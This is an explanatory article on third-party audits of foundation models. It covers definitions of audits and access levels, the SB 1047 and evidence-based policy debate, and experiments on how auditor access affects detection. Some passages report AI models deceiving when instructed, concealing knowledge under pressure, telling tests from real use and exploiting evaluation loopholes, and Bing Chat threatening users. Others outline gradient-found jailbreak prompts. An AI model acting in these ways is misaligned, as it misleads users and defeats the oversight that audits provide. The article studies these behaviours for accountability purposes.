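# Third-party audits of foundation models as a source of evidence of harm

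## What a third-party audit is and what counts as evidence of harm

In a third-party audit of an AI model, people outside the company that built it gather evidence about the model, the products that use it or the company itself, and report what they find. Such audits matter because the companies that build the largest models hold most of the information about them, including training data, internal test results, and records of what users typed and what the model replied. An outsider who suspects that a model has hurt someone usually needs the company's help to check.

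The models in question are mostly foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished. Other developers complete it, sometimes by training it further on a smaller, specialised data set (fine-tuning) and sometimes just by placing written instructions ahead of what the user types.

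Building many products on the same foundation model is economical, but it spreads faults. Bommasani and colleagues warned that when many products depend on a few models, each model becomes a single point of failure, because every adapted version inherits its flaws. Suppose a chatbot gives a person in acute distress advice that could get them badly hurt. If the fault lies in the foundation model, then a companion app, a homework helper and a shop's customer-service assistant built on that model may all have it. It may also appear in only one of them, because each maker adds its own instructions and filters, which can suppress the fault or bring it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the facilitation of self-harm and addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine.

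### Who audits, and for whom

Researchers commonly classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines first-party audits as those done by a company's own staff, second-party audits as those done by contractors, and third-party audits as those done by people with no contract with the company or obligation to it. Amazon's internal review of a hiring algorithm, which found that it discriminated against women, was a first-party audit. ProPublica's journalists carried out a third-party audit when they showed that a commercial risk score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

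Most disputes over what counts as a third-party audit concern contracted audits. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, contracted two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, to examine its code and test its performance on deliberately biased data. When pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many members of the academic community that had published it objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) takes the same strict position and warns of "audit washing", in which a contractor slants its findings to suit the client.

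*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines an audit differently, requiring formal access to the system. Under this definition, research by outsiders without such access is useful but is not an audit. The paper also classes contractors as self-assessors unless there are robust safeguards against their conflicts of interest.

Each of these two definitions excludes the other's best examples. ProPublica had no contract, so it is a model third party under Hartmann and colleagues' definition, but it also lacked formal access to the scoring system, which the other definition requires. An evaluator whom a company admits to its offices has plenty of access but almost always has a contract. Companies usually grant access by agreement, and agreements carry obligations, so auditors with more access tend to be less independent. It seems better to use "third-party audit" for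 any examination by outsiders who gather evidence and report on it, and to ask in each case what the auditor could see and what power the company had over the auditor.

METR is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). In its 2024 statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined. Because non-disclosure agreements covered the work, METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering the findings in a release decision. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version that OpenAI deployed. METR called these exercises informal pilots or research collaborations.

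Some of those reasons have weakened since. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Even so, METR still describes its work with developers as evaluations, incident investigations and "assessments". It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses a good deal of free model time from them, and a strict definition of independence would have to specify whether such support is allowed.

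Official and press usage is looser. Anthropic reports that the companies pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four "independent assessors", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In December Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also writes of "independent auditors".

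The definition of "audit" matters because the word implies, as it does in finance, that someone qualified has examined the books and vouches for them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor's mandate covers. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, and assessment as either or both. They define an audit as a systematic assessment that gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. By that definition, much of what the press calls auditing is assessment, at least until auditors have agreed standards to work to.

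### Company, model and application

Audits can also be divided by what the auditor examines. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers. A governance audit examines the company's quality management, its division of responsibilities, and its records of how it developed the model. A model audit tests the model's capabilities and limits, such as its truthfulness and robustness to unexpected prompts, after initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. An application audit checks whether a finished product's purpose is lawful and suits the underlying model, and tracks the product's effects on users before release and continuously afterwards.

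For the chatbot, a governance auditor would check whether anyone at the company is responsible for reading complaints about dangerous advice and has the authority to act on them. A model auditor would test how the model alone answers people in distress. An application auditor would test the companion app as its users have it, with its own instructions and filters in place. Mökander and colleagues intended the layers of auditing to inform one another, so that the application auditor can target known weaknesses of the model and the company can use records from the application in its next redesign. An auditor who stops at one layer risks what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, judging the whole from a part tested in isolation.

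Mökander and colleagues held that governance audits need the fullest access, including to documents and staff, while lower levels typically suffice for application audits. Lower access is enough to learn how a product answers, but probably not enough to learn what happened to the people who used it, because the company keeps the conversation records and receives the complaints. An outsider can test a companion app extensively without learning whether any of its users were harmed.

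### What the auditor can see

The now usual definitions of the levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). They refer to a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts; its activations, which are the values that pass through the network as it processes an input; and its gradients, which measure how small changes in an input or a weight would alter the output.

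| Access | What the auditor has | Example with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | The auditor writes messages in the manner of a distressed user and reads the replies |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate information as well | The auditor also sees the probability that the model gave to each possible next word |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune | The auditor retrains a copy until it no longer refuses, and checks whether dangerous advice lay underneath |
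| Outside-the-box | Information about how the company built and runs the model | The auditor reads users' complaints and the company's own test results from before release |

Access to a model's word probabilities can help an auditor find harmful replies that repeated testing might miss. Suppose that a message draws a refusal 96 times in 100 and dangerous advice the other 4 times, and that the first word of the reply decides which. An auditor with black-box access who sends the message 20 times has a 44 percent chance of seeing only refusals (0.96^20 ≈ 0.44). An auditor who can see the word probabilities would detect the 4 percent chance of dangerous advice after sending the message once.

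White-box access supports methods that queries alone cannot. An auditor can use gradients to search automatically for wordings that break the safeguards, and activations to study the mechanism behind a bad reply. The company can provide this access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Experiments are needed to determine how much each level of access adds in practice, which is the question in the title of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

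Outside-the-box access and white-box access are separate, and an auditor may have either without the other. An auditor who has all the weights of the chatbot's model but no records of its use can learn a great deal about the model but nothing about any user. Definitions of these terms vary somewhat, which matters when comparing audits. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access, and Mökander and colleagues use "white-box auditing" to include access to company documents and personnel.

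*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

### Four things an audit may show

Hartmann and colleagues describe outside auditors from universities and civil society as having two aims, to prevent future harm and to expose harm that has already happened. These aims call for different evidence. METR distinguishes between research on what agents can do, research on what they might do unprompted, and the investigation of incidents. Adding injury to these categories gives four findings to distinguish: that a model can do something dangerous, that it tends to do it, that it did it in use, and that someone suffered injury as a result.

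To show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, an auditor only has to make it do so once, by any means, including retraining it or writing a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the chatbot cannot give such advice, since a more skilful auditor might have succeeded. Even a clear success does not show how the chatbot responds to people in distress, because they do not retrain models and few of them write prompts to defeat safeguards.

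To show a tendency, the auditor needs realistic conditions and a count. If an auditor writes 1,000 conversations in the manner of distressed users and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 12 of them, the rate of 1.2 percent applies only to those conversations, that version of the model and those filters. Casper and colleagues note that an evaluator's choice of inputs biases black-box results, and here the bias could make the rate too high or too low. Real users may be vaguer than the scripts, or may talk to the chatbot for weeks before it gives a dangerous reply. If the scripts did resemble real conversations, and the product handled 100,000 of these a month, we would expect about 1,200 dangerous replies a month. That would be a serious reason to act, but it would still be an estimate that depends on how realistic the scripts are, not a record of dangerous replies to real users.

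A transcript of a real conversation records what the model told a user. It may come from the company's logs or from the user, who can save it without anyone's permission. The auditor then has to check that the transcript is authentic and complete, and that the user was in distress and not, say, writing fiction. Even a transcript that passes these checks doesn't establish that the user was harmed, because people often ignore advice, and this user may have closed the app and called a friend.

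Showing that a chatbot's advice injured someone requires proof of the injury and proof that the advice caused it. A hospital record can establish the injury. Causation is harder to prove, because people in distress are already more likely than others to come to harm, and some users of any widely used chatbot will be injured in the weeks after a conversation regardless of what it told them. An investigator would ask how soon the injury followed the advice, whether its details matched the advice, and what else was happening in the person's life. Comparing many users with similar people who never used the chatbot might show that users are injured more often, but it would not show whether the advice caused any particular injury. Mökander and colleagues acknowledged more generally that impacts are difficult to track through indirect causal chains.

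Only this last finding is demonstrated harm, meaning damage shown to have happened to an identifiable person, group or system. How much more evidence is needed to demonstrate harm depends on the kind of damage. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the log of the break-in may well record the damage too. ProPublica's count covered real defendants and so showed what the risk score did in use, but it did not establish whether a false flag led to a worse outcome in court for any particular defendant.

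A proven injury from a chatbot's advice implies that the chatbot gave the advice, and therefore that it could, but implies very little about its tendency to do so. One hospital case with a matching transcript could establish harm beyond reasonable dispute without showing whether the chatbot fails one distressed user in fifty or one in a million.

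## Whether audits should wait for proof of harm

Companies hold most of the evidence of harm from their foundation models, and outsiders need audits to get it. A government that required audits only after someone had demonstrated harm would therefore be demanding that evidence before giving outsiders the means to obtain it. But early rules are also risky, because they may address the wrong problem and be hard to repeal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

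The dilemma is milder for audits than for restrictions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model may have a dangerous flaw. Restricting the model would cost society 10 units, and the flaw, if it exists and nobody acts, would do 100 units of damage. Restriction then makes sense if the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent. A worried official who puts the chance at 30 percent will want to restrict the model, and a sceptical official who puts it at 1 percent will not. Now suppose an auditor could find out for certain at a cost of 0.5 units. The worried official's expected cost falls from 10 units to 3.5 (0.5 + 0.30 × 10), and the sceptic's falls from 1 unit to 0.6 (0.5 + 0.01 × 10). Both should want the audit, although they disagree about the restriction. With these figures, an audit is worth its cost if the chance of a flaw is between about 0.6 and 95 percent. This assumes that audits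 are cheap and accurate, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are.

### The dispute over SB 1047

The debate intensified in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed *SB 1047*, a bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". From January 2026, it would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

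Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He called for rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, although people often cite the veto as a demand for proof. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

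Others have asked for stronger evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other scholars argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani's standard would allow an audit requirement on modest evidence, since such a requirement commits a government to little, but Casado's stricter standard seems to rule it out.

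### Missing evidence as a reason for rules

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before acting makes evidence harder to get. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Good AI policy depends on good evidence about risks.
2. The existing evidence is thin and biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose.
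3. Governments can improve it by requiring companies to document their systems and admit outside assessors.
4. Such requirements cost much less than limits on what companies may build or release.
5. A lack of evidence is therefore a reason to adopt these requirements now, even where it is a reason to postpone limits.

Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Its replies sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the choices that had led to them.

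Full disclosure would not remove every bias in the evidence. Researchers can easily test whether a model produces openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice persists in models trained to avoid such statements and is harder to measure. There is also no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of disaster on every launch would still have about a one in twenty chance of nine straight successes.

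Casper and colleagues also point to the technology industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Large technology companies have also funded or employed most academic computer scientists at some point.

The evidence doesn't necessarily understate the danger. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an opposite bias in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. People who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast catastrophe, which probably inflates the forecasts. Both accounts could be right, and better evidence would help in either case. Audits would supply only some of that evidence. An auditor who can read a company's records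 can correct for selective disclosure, but has no special way to measure effects that other researchers can't.

The argument depends mostly on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Casper and colleagues define substantive regulation as limits on what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation as limits on how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The harm from a mistaken process rule can be as small as some unnecessary paperwork for a company that shouldn't have had to register.

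They propose 15 objectives for "evidence-seeking" policy:

1. government institutes that research AI risks and evaluate systems
2. registration of frontier (most advanced) models
3. documents on each model's intended uses, behaviour and scale
4. internal risk assessments
5. risk assessments by independent third parties
6. plans to reduce risks to society
7. monitoring reports after release
8. documents on security measures
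9. documents on computing power
10. documents on shutdown procedures
11. access to all these documents, redacted for the public and complete for the authorities
12. power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers
13. labels on AI-generated content
14. protection for whistleblowers
15. incident reporting

The independent assessor's report would have to cover access and methods as well as findings. According to Casper and colleagues, China, the EU and South Korea partly required such assessments in February 2025, while Brazil, Canada, the UK and the US did not require them.

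Casper and colleagues describe all 15 objectives as process rules that require no assumptions about which risks are real. Labels on AI-generated content don't fit that description well, because they change the product. Independent assessment fits it only if the developer may release the model whatever the assessor finds. If the model must pass the audit before release, the audit works as a licence, and the developer can fairly ask for the stronger evidence that a substantive limit needs. SB 1047 combined auditing with a substantive limit, since its auditors would have checked compliance with provisions that included the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

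### Common ground

Bommasani returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025 with 19 co-authors. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that their key idea is that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so a lack of evidence need not stop governments from acting. They want outsiders to test models before release and to publish the results, along with how much time and access they had. They also want companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, governments to monitor harm after release, and researchers who test models in good faith to have safe harbours (protection from account bans and legal action).

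This is close to what Casper and colleagues propose, although they sharply criticised the 2024 article. They called its milestones too vague to act on and objected that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The *Science* article lists its authors' company roles, and Bommasani acknowledges in the interview that people have used demands for evidence to hinder governance. The main remaining difference is that Bommasani speaks of giving companies incentives to accept outside testing, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Requiring it seems better if the aim is unbiased evidence, because companies with something to hide are the most likely to decline an incentive.

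The 2024 article also proposed a blueprint that would match capabilities or demonstrated harms to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI, compared this to "if-then commitments", under which a company promises certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The scheme depends on someone testing regularly and honestly for the capabilities or harms that would trigger a response. Transformer cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a reason to make companies' commitments legally binding.

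Support for gathering evidence has since spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asked policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. A draft of California's SB 53 had included yearly third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026, the state adopted two laws on independent AI evaluation and auditors, CIO Dive reported.

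### Marginal and speculative risks

Casado's case rests on false alarms and the harm done by responding to them. Many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release. Companies have since run far more powerful models for years, and Casado judges the effects on security threats to be minimal. Others warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had seen no meaningful example. Some responses to earlier technologies, such as backdoors in encryption, may have made people less secure. Casado's firm, a16z, holds in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* that existing law should apply first, and that any new law should define the marginal risk it addresses.

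Marginal risk is the right measure for decisions about restrictions. Suppose 12 of 1,000 distressed people who consult a chatbot come to harm, compared with 10 of 1,000 similar people who use a search engine. The chatbot's marginal harm is 2 per 1,000, and an auditor who reported only the 12 would mislead a regulator. But someone has to collect both numbers, and the chatbot's is hard to get without the company's records. Researchers can also run trials that compare people with and without a model, as Casado could point out. Such trials can show what a model adds to a novice's abilities, but they provide much less evidence about injuries among real users. Requiring audits to wait until we understand marginal risk would therefore postpone some of the work needed to understand it.

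Casado's factual claims are also out of date. Bengio and colleagues report documented use of AI in scams and growing evidence of its use in real cyberattacks, though there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled crime is.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, about estimates of catastrophe. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory covers it the way physics and records of small impacts cover asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

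Forecasters' track records cannot settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly, the two differ on only a share ε = 0.01 of events. On those events, the perfect forecaster's expected advantage under logarithmic scoring is also of order ε, so the average advantage over all events is about ε². Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

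Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of probability estimates of AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, including transparency. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends "evidence-seeking policies", along with incident reporting and legal protection for researchers. Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, identifies auditing as a point of agreement with people who find AI far more alarming. Their scepticism is therefore relevant to what audits should cover. An audit rule would depend on the estimates they distrust if it covered only hypothetical catastrophes, but not if it also covered injuries to chatbot users.

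### Burden and drift

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that their objectives would burden developers by arguing that documentation is far less burdensome than restriction, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This response is more convincing for registration than for third-party audits. Audits can require a company to give outsiders access to unreleased weights, protect users' conversations from them and delay a release while they work, none of which is necessary when the company tests its own model. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Casado quantifies these burdens.

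Audits may also lead companies to record less evidence for auditors to find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may use the documents in court. They propose making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare it across developers. A law can compel a formal risk report, but it will have more trouble getting engineers to put their doubts in an email that an auditor may read.

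Another worry is that rules requiring information will lead to more restrictive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from such information. That is a good answer if the information is balanced, but auditors look for harm, and none of the 15 objectives involves measuring the benefits that a restriction would sacrifice. Casper and colleagues argue that selective evidence distorts policy, so they should worry about this selection too.

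Kapoor and Narayanan make the worry more concrete, though they are criticising controls on who may have powerful models. They argue that a government trying to keep a capability scarce will need ever more demanding measures as the capability gets cheaper, perhaps ending in licences for every release. They recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. They ask people who want extraordinary powers to specify the limits in advance. An audit law could do this by stating what the auditor may see and what may follow from a bad report.

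### False assurance

A weak audit can be worse than none. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) argued in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* that policymakers need the information audits provide. But they warned that there were too few qualified auditors, that auditors often lacked access and that nobody had established criteria for a good result. They wrote that without the right incentives, audits could become "box-ticking exercises".

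Suppose the auditor in the earlier example finds the flaw only 30 percent of the time. When the model passes, the worried official's estimate falls from 30 percent to 23, still above the 10 percent at which restriction makes sense, so the official restricts the model anyway and has wasted the fee. The sceptic's expected cost rises from 1 unit to 1.23. If the worried official instead treats a pass as proof of safety, the expected cost rises to 22.4 units, more than twice the cost of restricting the model without an audit. An audit requirement therefore isn't justified just because audits are cheap and impose a light legal burden, and step 3 of Casper and colleagues' argument holds only for audits good enough to change a sensible person's decision.

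Many tests may not be that good. According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Publishing the auditor's methods and level of access, as both Bommasani and Casper propose, would help expert readers give less weight to a pass on a weak test, but most users will see only that the model passed. Thornton and colleagues suggest having several independent auditors examine the same company and comparing their findings. This should expose a careless auditor, but not a flaw that none of them has enough access to find. Auditors may also fail to report what they find, a problem researchers have studied in field trials in other industries.

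### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also draw on history, writing that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and called for more evidence, which delayed regulation until long after it was needed. They print a statement on tobacco from 1965, one on climate from 1990 and one from the Lofgren letter of 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are strikingly similar, but an honest sceptic facing a false alarm would use much the same words. A financial interest does not refute an argument either. Casado volunteered to Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias", but that does not weaken the point about marginal risk.

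The evidence was different too. The tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, since the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, but little evidence existed for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. Ozone is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. But all four of these alarms proved right. GPT-2 and encryption are counterexamples, and neither side has counted how often an industry's call for more evidence turned out to be justified.

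*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, which is not what we would expect if companies were swamping regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. It did not examine lobbying or the funding of research, and a count of citations cannot show what a company knows and leaves out.

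The case for audits rests on who holds the information and what a good audit would cost, so it does not need the example of tobacco. The history of fossil fuels does add to it, because companies misled the public about climate change while predicting severe harm in their own internal reports. When a company knows more than its critics can find out, its request for more proof deserves little weight until outsiders have seen its records.

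## Experiments on how access changes what an auditor can detect

An audit is useful only if it is accurate enough to change a decision, and its accuracy depends partly on what the company lets the auditor see. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. They expected that auditors with deeper access could run stronger attacks, interpret the model's internals, fine-tune the model and consult the company's documents.

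The harmful prompts that an auditor finds with gradients often look like gibberish, which a human tester would rarely think to type. Outsiders can get some of this benefit without the company's help. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

Interpretation might provide some evidence that a fault is absent. If an auditor worries that a model panders to users by adapting to their politics, testing can only show whether it did so in particular cases. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have little to adapt to. Fine-tuning can bring back suppressed abilities with only a few examples. Documents can help an auditor decide where to look. Researchers who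 searched widely used training sets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and an auditor who knows which tests the company has run can run different ones.

These are good reasons to expect access to help, but Casper and colleagues surveyed methods and did not measure how much access improves an audit. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but their own paper contains no experiment that varies access while holding everything else fixed.

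### Trading access for data and computing power

Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho report experiments of that kind in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which appeared in November 2026. They varied the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as well as the access, because a company that refuses to open up its model may still agree to more queries. Their method goes roughly as follows:

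1. Choose something to detect, in models for which the researchers already know the right answer.
2. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job.
3. Give the probe a set level of access, a set number of queries and a set number of adjustable parameters, which stands for computing power.
4. Score the probe on cases it has not met, and repeat for every combination of the three resources.
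5. Draw level curves, which join combinations with equal scores as contour lines on a map join points of equal height.

An auditor can trade access for queries, or the reverse, if a level curve joins a point with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries. If the curve is parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't help the auditor detect more.

The lowest level of access is the model's output alone. Next come the probabilities or raw score behind the output, and then the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. This is much less access than Casper and colleagues wanted. The probes cannot compute gradients or fine-tune the model, and they get no documents, so the experiments measure only what an auditor gains by reading activations. The scores are lower bounds in the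 sense that a better probe might do more with the same resources. But the scores in the level curves are also somewhat too high, because they come from the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by performance on the test cases.

One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, meaning the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

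Here f(x) is the prediction for person x, and A is the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, and rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that its size varied widely. Extra access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

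This makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main obstacle is sampling error. Suppose a classifier accepts half of each group, and an auditor sends n queries, half from each group, and compares the acceptance rates. The standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n. With 100 queries the error is 0.1, which would still hide many gaps that matter to job applicants. With 10,000 it falls to 0.01, and sending more queries requires no access to the classifier's internals. ProPublica's audit of the risk score had the same structure, so the journalists could do it with records of many defendants and no help from the company.

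Access mattered far more for detecting falsified answers. In this task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and, to make the fraud hard to spot, chose the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. When the probe received only the yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had, because a bare "yes" doesn't indicate which input produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

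Those gains bring the AUROC to about 0.69. Given one falsified answer and one honest one, an average probe with full access to the layers would score the false one as more suspicious about 69 times in 100. That is much better than guessing, but too unreliable to support an accusation of fraud. The experiment also made detection easier in one respect, because the cheating developer handed over real activations, only for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them. The classifiers they tested were also much smaller than a chatbot, each taking just five numbers as input.

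The lie detection task did use large language models, four of them, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had judged whether some 450 statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had received that instruction and got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. These were the average AUROCs:

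| | 100 labelled transcripts | 3,000 labelled transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 follows from the statement that going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds about 0.17 without hidden layers.)

Given 100 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe misranks about 27 of every 100 pairs of one lie and one honest reply. Increasing the number of transcripts to 3,000 reduces that to 10, and adding a single hidden layer instead reduces it to 8. A company that would rather not share activations could therefore nearly make up for it by supplying 2,900 more transcripts. But an auditor who can tolerate only 2 misranked pairs in 100 needs both the extra transcripts and access to hidden layers, at least within the range that Goyal and colleagues tried. The company could still keep most of its model private, because each layer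 after the first added 0.01 or less to the probe's score.

How well extra transcripts make up for limited access varies by model. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model was also the only one for which extra transcripts could replace access to hidden layers. A regulator who determined the right level of access for one model could therefore easily get it wrong for another.

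The experiment probably overstates how useful hidden layers would be to a competent human auditor. The probe receives each reply as a compressed count of its words, which doesn't show whether the statement is true. Someone with an encyclopedia would catch most of these lies with no access, since each is a wrong answer to a factual question. Activations should matter more when outsiders cannot look up the truth, such as when a model conceals its abilities. But the auditor will then have trouble finding 100 reliably labeled transcripts to train a probe on.

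Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on easy lies and tested it on harder ones, as an auditor might. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of the harder lies, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In others, similar pressure led the model to choose a different answer from its usual one, and on these the probes did no better than guessing (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). Extra transcripts of the easy lies usually made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse at catching the harder ones. Extra access also made the probes worse on the changed answers, perhaps because they had learned to recognise an instruction to deceive instead of a lie.

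By a rough calculation, the fall in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.67 reduces the share of lies caught from about 90 percent to about 15 percent. This assumes that the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the auditor accepts wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest replies. Even with the better probe, a flag would not establish that a particular reply was a lie. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the probe would flag 5,085 of 100,000 replies, and 90 of those flags would be correct.

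### Auditing games

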